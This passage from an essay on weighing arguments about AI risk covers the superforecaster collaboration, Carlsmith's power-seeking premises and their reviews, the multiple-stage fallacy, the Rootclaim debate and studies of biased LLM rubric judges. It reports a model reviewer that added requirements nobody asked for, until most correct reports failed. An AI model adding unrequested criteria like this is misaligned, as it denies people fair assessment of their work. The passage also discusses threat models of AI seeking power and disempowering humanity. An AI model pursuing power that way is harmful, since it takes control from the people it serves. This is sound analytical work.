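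Not everyone responded like the pair in the middle. The same question would close 23% of the gap between another sceptic and another concerned participant. Unlike Blake, the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found these abilities. That tenfold rise is a large response to one piece of evidence, but it would still leave the sceptic far below the concerned group.

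There is also reason to doubt the scores. The researchers twice asked how likely an existential catastrophe would be if two AI disasters happened, the second worse than the first. They allowed about ten minutes for the first answer and about an hour for the later one. The concerned participants' median estimate was 37% in the quick version. In the slow version it was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. With more time to think, people may have decided that an early disaster would frighten governments into action. Individual answers to the slow version ranged from 6% to 90%.

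People also seem to have been poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants mostly expected particular AI policies to have little effect on their risk estimates, yet within weeks several had lowered those estimates because governments were paying attention. A score based on such predictions can rank questions only roughly, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that chance could explain much of the ranking.

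### Closer agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of at least one of these happening in the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave a 30% chance.

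| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes | 60% | 70% |

(The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks, about the same as the concerned group's 88%. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Sceptics thought it would take a very long time to automate the last few tasks, develop the robotics and spread the technology through society. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 and then not use it widely, compared with 4% among the concerned.

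This shows that part of the disagreement is about timing, which the question about 2100 had hidden. We can infer little else from the similar totals, because the groups expected different outcomes. The concerned group's total depended heavily on extinction this century, while the sceptics gave much more weight to less extreme harms and later dates. The totals also depend on forecasts a thousand years ahead, and nobody has a track record at that range.

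The groups also differed sharply on economic growth, another long-range topic. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Every sceptic's estimate was below the lowest in the concerned group. The 22 participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI. If the participants had debated only growth rates, they would have missed this second disagreement.

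### Cruxes on which evidence has come in

AI has advanced fast enough since 2023 that some evidence is already available. The question about AI beating ten superforecasters is close to being answered. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicted parity within about six months and quoted a few leading superforecasters who were no longer sure they could beat the bots. The near ties in the 2026 Metaculus contests also suggest that parity is close.

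Even a clear win for the bots would be little evidence about which side was right. The concerned group had been more confident that AI would beat the superforecasters, but by the participants' own account in 2023, the result should not change either group's views much. They expected a breakthrough in mathematics to change their views just as little. One question asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem or an open Millennium Prize problem. The sceptics thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did, and the median concerned participant's answers implied that a "yes" would be slightly reassuring.

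Other popular topics had just as little effect on people's estimates. The median person in each group would not change their estimate at all if American economic growth averaged 4% a year to 2030, or if the U.S. government required companies to test AI systems before release.

But participants gave these answers one question at a time, usually after about ten minutes' thought. They did not say what they would conclude if AI beat expectations in mathematics, forecasting and several other fields within a few years. A sceptic whose main argument was that dangerous AI would take centuries has more reason to reconsider after several such surprises than after one. The researchers could learn something by asking the same 22 people again now, without waiting for 2030.

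In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts used the Delphi method to judge 24 risks from AI. They rated every risk as more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. Such outcomes need not threaten humanity's survival, so these ratings don't contradict the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about their speed and scale. Because the institute questions the panel repeatedly, the results could show whether opinions converge as evidence arrives, which a single survey can't do. The institute revised its first report after readers found an error in how it had presented a question asking people to predict others' answers.

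### Why the two sides did not converge

Weak cruxes are part of the explanation. A question that resolves in 2030 leaves 70 years in which things could go well or badly. The project also scored each question separately, so it could not find combinations of questions that would have changed people's minds more. But better questions would not have helped Blake and Yael much if they still drew such different conclusions from the answers.

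Different priors explain more of the failure to converge. At the start, the concerned group's median odds of catastrophe were about 330 times the sceptics', and at the end they were still about 210 times as high. Suppose both groups then saw evidence that was ten times as likely if catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't, and both applied Bayes' rule perfectly. The median sceptic's probability of catastrophe would rise from 0.12% to 1.2%, and the median concerned participant's from 20% to 71%. The gap between them would grow from 20 to 70 percentage points, even though they agreed completely about the evidence. Failure to converge therefore doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly, especially as eight weeks of discussion produced arguments but little new evidence about AI.

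But an opponent's opinion is also evidence. If Blake and Yael had considered each other equally good judges of the question, he should have raised his estimate of 0.2% a lot after seeing her 22.9%, and she should have lowered hers. Both groups evidently thought the other's judgement on this subject was poor. One sceptic said this about the safety researchers, explaining that because their current arguments had not convinced him, he saw no reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

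According to Rosenberg and colleagues, concerned participants put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics preferred to look at how often similar things had happened. This describes much of the discussion fairly well, but both sides used chains of steps. A concerned participant known as Teshi noticed that sceptics listed the things that had to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities, while concerned people did the same with the things that had to go right for it to survive. With five steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%. The gap comes almost entirely from whether survival or extinction is treated as the default, and neither calculation gives a reason for choosing one over the other.

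The groups defended their defaults with different precedents. Sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants cited the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Choosing between these precedents is much like choosing a prior, and participants had the least evidence for this step.

Readers of the institute's summary offered less flattering explanations. One argued that people who work on AI safety have a motive to believe in the danger, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, whereas superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimate from 0.1% to 2%. The same reader conceded that superforecasters might be biased too, for instance because their reputation rests on methods that favour the status quo. The study can't test these explanations,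 though the only clear change in the concerned group was towards less worry, which would be surprising if its members were strongly attached to believing in the danger.

The lack of movement was not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of these scholars had run new studies together, so they had more to learn from than the AI participants did.

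Another reader suggested that sceptics can say that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone predicting a break with the past has to supply a theory. On that view, the concerned group argues at length because its position requires it, not because it likes theory in general. A third reader asked whether concerned people trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects or only on AI. Researchers could find out by giving both groups such arguments about past events whose outcomes the participants did not know. The results would also show which group was better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones.

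## Published attempts to score an argument premise by premise

Long theoretical arguments like those that divided the two groups are easier to examine when someone writes out every step and says how likely it is. In the best-known attempt, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Open Philanthropy research analyst Carlsmith (2021) divided the case for concern into six premises and gave each a probability.

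The argument is about what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, business strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people. His premises, all for the period up to 2070, are:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
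2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
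6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith could multiply them to get about 5%. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. This definition is broader than the 2023 collaboration's, so his 5% isn't directly comparable with its figures.

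He explains most of the ratings. He gives the third premise 40% because developers select AI systems for good behaviour without directly controlling their aims, but testing should expose many problems before anyone uses the systems. He gives the fifth 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the defeat of humanity. He bases the first on a forecast of AI progress that he does not discuss, and he says he hasn't thought much about the sixth.

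In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without publishing new ratings for the premises. Faster AI progress can't fully explain the change, because even certainty about the first premise would raise the product of the six ratings only to 8%. He must also have become more confident in a later premise, or more worried about dangers the six premises leave out.

Small changes in the ratings can change the product a lot. If a reader raises them to 80, 90, 55, 80, 55 and 98%, the product is 17%. Lowering each original rating by the same amount, to 50, 70, 25, 50, 25 and 92%, gives 1%. No rating moves by more than 15 points from its original value, and few people could say with confidence whether their belief in the third premise is nearer 40 or 55%. Two readers who start out believing 1% and 17% could therefore each fill in the sheet honestly and get their own figure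 back, much as small biases in likelihood ratios add up over many rows.

Carlsmith's own low and high ratings gave results from about 1 to 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1 and 10%, depending on his mood and what he was considering at the time. He published the numbers because he thought a phrase like "significant risk" would be less informative, but asked readers not to rely on them heavily.

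He also had two general doubts about the argument. It describes a very specific future, and such visions usually turn out wrong, and the people he talks to most about AI risk are mostly people who worry about it. He tried to allow for both doubts within the six ratings, so a reader can't tell how much of the 40% for the third premise reflects the difficulty of the engineering and how much is a discount for these doubts. His ratings would have been easier to check if he had left the discount out of them and applied it once at the end.

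### Other people's ratings of the same premises

Open Philanthropy invited reviews of the argument. Twelve of these appear in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), which Carlsmith compiled and later extended. The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The table compares four of the reviewers with Carlsmith and a group of superforecasters who rated the premises later.

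| Premise | Carlsmith | Wallace | Anonymous engineer | Thorstad | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | 65% | 10% | 90% | 75% | 77% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Hard to make safe | 40% | 30% | 80% | 0.1% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 95% | 10% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 75% | 90% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
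| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | – | 70% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 2% | 2% | 0.00002% | 65% | 1% |

David Wallace and the anonymous engineer both gave 2% overall, so a survey of totals alone would have shown them agreeing, but their reasons were nearly opposite. Wallace thought APS systems unlikely by 2070 but expected serious damage if people built them without solving the safety problem. The engineer was almost sure that APS systems would be possible, and expected early accidents to prompt corrections before the damage reached a trillion dollars. If APS systems arrived next year, Wallace would have to become much more worried, while the engineer's view would hardly need to change.

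David Thorstad's estimate is tiny because of two ratings, 0.1% for the third premise and 0.5% for the fifth. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both, his estimate would be 0.7%, about 32,000 times as high. He asked for a better argument for instrumental convergence, which the concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration also relied on. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he still finds that none of the leading defences of the idea supports a version strong enough for Carlsmith's conclusion. If he is right, Carlsmith's ratings lose much of their support. But a claim without a good argument can still be true, so a rating of 0.1% needs positive reasons to think that safe systems will be about as easy to build as dangerous ones.

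Good Judgment organised the superforecasters' review under a $231,000 contract from Open Philanthropy. The superforecasters first rated the premises working alone, then questioned one another's views online and gave final answers in May 2023. Their median ratings put the combined chance of the first three premises at 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. But they gave the last three a combined chance of only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They therefore disagreed with him mostly about whether people could contain dangerous AI systems after building them, and little about how fast AI would advance.

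Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. He had not found the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive, was unsure how far to trust their skill on long-range questions, and had already expected many thoughtful people to be less worried than he was. He also thought the sixth premise was largely an ethical question, on which a forecasting record is little evidence of good judgement. That is a fair point, but replacing their 40% on that premise with his 95% would raise the product of their median ratings to only 0.5%.

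### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he won the nomination.

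Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, used this case to describe what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone splits an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies, and concludes that the event is very unlikely. He identifies three mistakes behind it:

- People fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had already happened.
- They forget that the event could happen without some of the stages.
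- They avoid probabilities near 100%, so every extra stage lowers the answer.

The first mistake, ignoring what earlier failures imply about later ones, can produce a large error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that society is equally likely to be careful or careless with AI, and that each of three failures independently has an 80% chance in a careless society and a 20% chance in a careful one. A scorer who doesn't know which society we live in gives each failure 50%, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, or 26%, because each failure makes it more likely that society is careless. The second failure has a 68% chance given the first, and the third has a 76% chance given the first two. Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises could easily be linked in this way.

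The Trump case is weak evidence against the method, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future technology could revive people frozen after death. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had considered other routes to revival, but found them very unlikely. He added that businesses routinely multiply the success rates of successive steps to predict how many customers will complete a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the total. But a business can measure the rate at each step, and nobody can do that for Carlsmith's premises.

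Kaufman admitted that his first version had too many entries for "other" problems. Together they gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for reasons he hadn't named, which is an example of the unpacking effect. In a later version he took most of the probability out of "other" because discussing the list with people had made him more confident that it was complete.

Carlsmith discussed all three mistakes in his report. He treated his 5% as a minimum because catastrophe could come by other routes, such as people building APS systems out of curiosity rather than because of strong incentives. He thought such routes might add a percentage point or two. To see whether the number of premises mattered, he rewrote the argument with three premises, which he rated at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he was trying to keep his answers consistent, so the match is little evidence that the original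 was free of bias. A better test would randomly assign different people to each version. Using fewer premises can also hide steps that all have to succeed.

Two of the other responses fit Yudkowsky's prediction that multiplying gives low answers. Daniel Kokotajlo's ratings multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' median ratings multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Kokotajlo may have included other routes to catastrophe in his overall estimate, though, and the superforecasters' gap could arise because multiplying a group's median ratings does not generally give the median of its members' products.

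Another reply is to split the opposite claim into premises too. Nate Soares, the most pessimistic reviewer, objected that survival also depends on many things going right. A participant in the 2023 collaboration noticed that each side multiplied the steps it thought the other outcome required. Carlsmith did write a version about avoiding catastrophe, but he reversed each premise of the original, so humanity is safe if any one of the original premises is false. That version gives a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe and does not answer Soares's objection.

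A fuller test would also list conditions that are together enough for a good outcome. Suppose there are four, such as a reliable safety method and its use by every major developer, and each has an 85% chance given the ones before it. Multiplying them gives a good outcome a probability of at least 52%. If Carlsmith's premises give catastrophe a probability of at least 5%, the risk is somewhere between 5% and 48%. To narrow that range, the scorer has to consider the remaining 43%, the futures that fit neither list, which either calculation alone would have left out.

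### The Rootclaim debate

Similar problems arose in a dispute over whether COVID-19 came from wild animals or leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Rootclaim, a project founded by the entrepreneur Saar Wilf, applies Bayes' rule to public controversies. To judge whether Vladimir Putin had cancer, for instance, it started from the 14% rate among Russian men in their sixties and lowered it for his healthy habits. It then divided the odds by four because he had not disappeared from public life, divided them by two because he had kept his hair, and multiplied them by six because his face looked swollen. These steps give about 7%, which Rootclaim raised to a final estimate of 14% after considering further evidence.

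Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of Rootclaim's conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer who had researched the origin of COVID-19 as a hobby, bet against its conclusion that the virus leaked from a laboratory. *Practically-A-Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the contest. The two men agreed on two judges, Will van Treuren, who has a background in immunology, and Eric Stansifer, a mathematician with experience in virology. Over three long sessions, Wilf and Miller argued about the first known cases, the virus's genes and how to combine the evidence.

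Miller's main evidence was that the first officially confirmed cases were at a market that sold wild animals. Wilf stressed that the outbreak began in a city with a major coronavirus laboratory, and that the virus has an unusual genetic insertion that helps it infect human cells. Both judges decided in favour of a natural origin. Wilf did not change his mind, and by the end of the debate Rootclaim gave a leak an even higher probability than before.

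The judges each made their own calculations, as did Alexander and another viewer, Daniel Filan. The table also shows what their verdicts would have been if they had accepted Wilf's figure for the market cases and changed nothing else.

| Estimate by | Market cases favour natural origin by | Final odds | With Wilf's figure for the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilf | 2 to 1 | 533 to 1 for a leak | 533 to 1 for a leak |
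| Stansifer | 2,000 to 1 | 1,302 to 1 for natural origin | 1.3 to 1 for natural origin |
| Van Treuren | 1,000 to 1 | 285 to 1 for natural origin | 1.8 to 1 for a leak |
| Alexander | 500 to 1 | 17 to 1 for natural origin | 15 to 1 for a leak |
| Filan | 333 to 1 | 25 to 1 for natural origin | 7 to 1 for a leak |

The highest and lowest of these odds differ by a factor of about 700,000. Alexander puts the full spread at 23 orders of magnitude, but that includes figures from Miller that favoured a natural origin by about 5 × 10²⁰ to 1. In *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander explains that Miller had not meant them seriously.

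Most of the verdicts depend on a single row, so the calculations did isolate the main point of disagreement. Wilf agreed, but he objected to the large ratios. Miller had argued that only about one in 10,000 residents of Wuhan worked at the market, so a leaked virus had a one in 10,000 chance of first appearing there. Wilf replied that a busy indoor market is a likely place for an early cluster wherever the virus came from. He also pointed out that a likelihood ratio must include the chance that a natural outbreak would first appear at such a market. He put that chance at 3% at most, which lowers the ratio from 10,000 to at most 300, even before any allowance for crowding.

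Wilf also thought the judges had penalised him for being careful. In *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), he says his side avoided extreme ratios on principle, because any argument might contain a mistake. He could have claimed that the genetic insertion had a one in a million chance of arising naturally, but he counted it as only 20 to 1 in favour of a leak. If one side allows for its own mistakes and the other doesn't, even a judge who finds them equally convincing will favour the less cautious side. The remedy is to apply the same allowance to both. But Alexander notes that too much modesty also misleads. If someone lists 100 reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow and gives each a 1% chance, the sun's chance of rising comes out at only 37%.

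The multiple-stage problem also arose in the debate. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a laboratory would choose the unusual genetic sequence in the insertion, and a 1 in 20 chance that it would add a further odd feature. Multiplying these gives 1 in 200, but that assumes the two choices are independent. A scientist who makes one strange choice may be testing strange designs, which would make the second much more likely.

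Neither judge relied mainly on the numbers. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words of reasoning and then doubted whether a Bayesian calculation was appropriate. Van Treuren was relieved when his calculation agreed with his intuition, and said of such methods, "I think they maximize legibility, not objectivity."

More formal work has not settled the matter. *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19* splits the evidence into four parts with ratios of 2.3, 20, 27 and 12, which multiply to about 14,900 to 1 in favour of a leak. It counts the pattern of cases among the market's vendors as 12 to 1 for a leak, whereas both judges thought the first market cases strongly favoured a natural origin. A post on Gelman's statistics blog, *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis of the origins of covid?* (2025), answers "I don't know" and explains that the main difficulty is in the likelihoods, more than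 in the priors.

The debate shows that people can share the same evidence, use the same rule and still reach very different estimates. It doesn't show which estimate is right, because the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute, or that the method did worse than ordinary judgement. As Alexander points out, people who never use Bayes' rule are also certain of opposite answers, and two people who are 99% sure of opposite answers have odds that differ by a factor of about 10,000. The people estimating the origin of COVID-19 had maps of cases and the virus's complete genome, whereas Carlsmith's reviewers were judging systems that did not yet exist.

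Alexander suggested that Wilf train five people in the method and see whether they reached the same answers without comparing notes. That would be a good test of reliability, though five people with the same teacher might learn the same mistakes.

### Linking the whole debate in one model

Carlsmith's chain has one route to catastrophe, whereas *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map the main hypotheses and disagreements in the whole debate, and how they affect one another. The team started from an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, reviewed the literature and consulted experts. Their software works much like a BARD network, except that an arrow need not indicate causation. Users can enter their own probabilities or an average of experts' estimates.

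This design addresses two parts of the multiple-stage objection. The map includes several routes to disaster, including a sudden takeover by one AI system and a gradual loss of control to many. It also includes two ways to prevent disaster, either by making AI safe in advance or by correcting problems as they appear. If two steps depend on the same thing, such as whether advanced AI pursues goals of its own, arrows from the same box can lead to both, so the calculation no longer treats them as independent.

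The model requires a great many judgements. A yes-or-no box with five yes-or-no boxes feeding into it needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of inputs, and most of those combinations have never occurred. A prior belief can also affect more of the estimates than it would in a chain of premises. The model begins with analogies, such as the comparison between AI and human evolution, and these affect its estimates of both when advanced AI will arrive and how suddenly it will improve. Someone who finds the comparison persuasive will therefore get more alarming estimates in several parts of the model.

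The project separated out the general discount that Carlsmith had mixed into his ratings. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on automating such models, describes a demonstration of the software that used Carlsmith's argument as an "inside view". The diagram combined this with separate "outside-view" priors, using weights that users could see. Nobody can check that the weights are correct, but two users can tell whether they disagree about the argument or about how far to trust arguments of that kind.

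No standard structure or set of numbers has emerged for these arguments. The workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes most work on catastrophic AI risks as still qualitative, with disagreement over how the scenarios fit together and the values of the main quantities. This makes the work hard to use for setting risk limits or choosing between policies.

### Prizes for changing a probability

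Two funders tried scoring arguments by how far they moved the funders' own probability estimates. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published an estimate of a 15% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved its estimate down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%.

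An essay arguing for more danger needed a stronger case to win the top prize than one arguing for less. Moving from 15% to 3% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 6, while moving from 15% to 75% takes a ratio of 17, about three times as large. The fund could have avoided this difference by setting both thresholds the same factor away from the starting odds.

FTX collapsed that November, and Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in its place. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 for six essays on when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. The panelists would reward essays that informed their thinking, for instance by changing a panelist's central estimate. There were 135 entries. Most of the winners, including "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default", argued that the danger was lower or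 AGI further away than many people at the foundation believed.

Jason Schukraft, who helped run the contest, said the winning essays had not collectively moved the judges' views much, so their selection was not a sign that the foundation had become less worried. The judges had been looking for the best challenges to what they already believed, so sceptical winners were to be expected. Schukraft also writes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different essays.

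How far an essay shifts the judges' probabilities is a poor measure of its quality, because the shift depends on what the judges already know. A sound argument won't change their probabilities if they have heard it before. They may all be persuaded by a new but mistaken argument until someone finds the error. The funders could have reduced this problem by asking the judges for their probabilities again a year later, after critics had replied to the essays.

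Open Philanthropy gave its largest single award, $75,000, to the Forecasting Research Institute, which had not entered the contest, for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to the foundation's view of AI, although the main finding was about what other people believed.

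## Language models as scorers of arguments

A funder that distrusts its judges' prior beliefs could use a language model to score the essays instead. A model can score thousands of arguments overnight, and the results can look neutral because the model has no career in the field and gives reasons for every score. Developers already use such scores to compare and train AI systems, and people use models for briefings on disputed questions. An error in one widely used model could therefore affect many verdicts at once.

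A model applying a rubric receives instructions, the text and the criteria in a single prompt, then usually writes a short assessment and a score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score each aspect of quality separately, from atomic ones, which consist of yes-or-no questions. The scoring model might use an analytic rubric to rate Ruth's treatment of alternatives from 1 to 5, or an atomic one to check whether she considers that the further training could have taught the model chemistry. A separate rule then combines the answers, for instance by adding them up or by failing any text that gets even one "no".

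### The layout of the scoring sheet

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order in which a five-point scale lists its scores affects which score a language model chooses. Six freely downloadable models marked the same texts with the score descriptions in ten different orders. Each score appeared twice in every position, so a model unaffected by the order would choose each position 20% of the time. When marking summaries of news articles, Gemma-3-27B chose the score listed last 31% of the time and the score listed first 12% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B chose the score listed first 28% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference.

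The order of the criteria also mattered. When a model scored several criteria in one request, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score by as much as 0.8 points out of 5. Shifts like these can change the winner of a contest. Each prompt had four competing answers, and on 15 to 41% of prompts the best answer under the usual order of scores was different from the best under an average of ten orders. (Some of the answers may have been nearly equal in quality.)

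Telling the models to ignore the order made no difference. Giving them worked reference points for the two ends of the scale, much as the venture capitalists compared a founder with people they already knew, reduced the position preference by about a third. Averaging over different orders worked best. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human raters that ten orders gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating the same order ten times gave only 8%, so a user who gets the same mark ten times from the same question has learned very little about whether the mark is sound.

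A criterion's score can also depend on which other criteria the model assesses with it. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares models' verdicts on medical conversations when they judged criteria in separate requests and when they judged up to ten together. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of criteria, but all its verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. When the models repeated an identical test, their verdicts matched at least 98% of the time, so chance variation can't explain the difference.

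One remedy is to judge each criterion separately, as Kahneman advised human assessors to do, although this takes one request per criterion. The researchers also trained models to give the same verdicts when judging the criteria together as when judging them separately. On scientific questions, the share of answers for which Qwen3-8B's joint and separate verdicts matched on every criterion rose from 22 to 59%. But more consistent verdicts were not always more accurate. After similar training on the medical conversations, the same model's joint verdicts agreed with those of GPT-4.1, the reference judge, 73% of the time, down from 77%.

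Newer models may be less prone to this fault. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that putting the same yes-or-no question in a shorter or longer list changed 2 to 4% of a Claude model's answers, about as many as rerunning the test did.

Reversing the scale is another way to check whether a model follows the descriptions or habitually picks certain numbers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, told seven models that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converted the scores back. Gemma-4-31B gave summaries the same score 98% of the time when it used the normal scale twice, but only 81% of the time when the second scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. Reversal lowered agreement by more than two percentage points in 30 of the 35 pairings of the seven models with five collections of texts.

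Averaging the two directions brought scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, though the gains were small. Reversal usually had the least effect on criteria that a model could check against a source, such as whether a summary contradicted the article. It affected coherence and relevance more, and these are closer to what a judge of arguments must assess.

These layout effects are systematic, but they do not depend on which side an argument supports. When someone compares arguments for and against AI risk, the effects act mostly as noise, and averaging over layouts reduces them. They would make a user's prior belief look like a result of the scoring only if the user tried several layouts and reported the most welcome result. Interference between criteria comes closer to doing this, because a low mark for an unwelcome conclusion could lower the marks for sources and clarity.

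### Verdicts that come from the rubric

Laundering is a more serious possibility when a model's verdict is largely predictable before the model reads the argument. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to predict a judge's verdicts on medical answers from the wording of each criterion alone. With passes and fails given equal weight, the program was right 80 to 88% of the time, depending on which model had written the answers, compared with 50% for guessing.

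An innocent explanation is that some criteria are harder to meet than others, just as an experienced teacher can guess which exam questions most pupils will fail. The results of a second test are harder to explain this way. For 493 criteria, the researchers had another model write one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, passed the first and failed the second in only 38% of pairs. It did the opposite in 18% and gave both answers the same verdict in 44%. Tossing a coin for each answer would produce 25%, 25% and 50% on average.

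The researchers also reversed the meaning of criteria without changing the answers. The verdict changed as expected in 17% of cases for answers by one model and 32% for answers by another. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct, because an answer that never mentions antibiotics fails both a criterion that requires recommending them and one that requires advising against them. The judge was a small model from 2024, and current models would probably do much better. Anyone planning to use a model to score arguments about AI risk could run a similar check by giving it pairs of arguments that differ only in whether they meet the criterion.

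A model that reviews a rubric can also add its own requirements to it. Asgari and colleagues invented 12 cloud computing systems with known security weaknesses and wrote 108 reports on them, 36 of which were correct. A report passed only if the judge answered "yes" to every question in the rubric. A Claude model passed 97% of the correct reports when it used a rubric written by a person, with about six questions per system. The researchers then had another Claude model review the questions for ambiguity and gaps. After four rounds of review, only 6% of the correct reports passed, mainly because the reviewer had added requirements that were not part of the task, such as giving advice on fixing the weaknesses.

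Reviews could also make a rubric too lenient. One rubric included a question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. The reviewer removed this question from nearly every system's list, calling it vague in one of its notes. In two runs, the share of unexpected omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to 25% in one and 8% in the other.

Requiring a "yes" to every question made excessive strictness worse. If each of ten questions wrongly fails 5% of good reports, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of good reports will pass all ten. For one model-written rubric, allowing a single "no" raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to 69%.

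Using a different judge did not reveal the problem, because three Claude models applied the revised rubrics in almost the same way. The model's own tests did not reveal it either. When it wrote 72 test reports for a faulty rubric, the judge agreed with its intended verdict on at least 71, yet the rubric was failing 94% of the correct reports. This fault most resembles laundering a prior, because the reviewer's idea of a good report enters through the criteria and even perfectly fair marking turns it into a score. A panel of models could have a very high ICC under such a rubric, just as a panel of people can when they all favour the same conclusion.

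Examples with known answers were the most effective remedy. When a model was given 36 reports marked only "pass" or "fail", its revised rubric passed more than 80% of correct reports, up from 6%. Letting the reviewer delete or merge questions, but not add any, prevented the damage on the security reports, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on a set of summaries. Asgari and colleagues also protected questions that came from people or from marked examples, and tested all other changes against those examples. This kept nine of ten series of revisions within five percentage points of their starting quality.

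People on both sides of the AI dispute could agree on some examples of good and bad reasoning and check whether a revised rubric still distinguishes the good from the bad, even though nobody can supply examples of correct forecasts about 2100.

### One AI adviser or two

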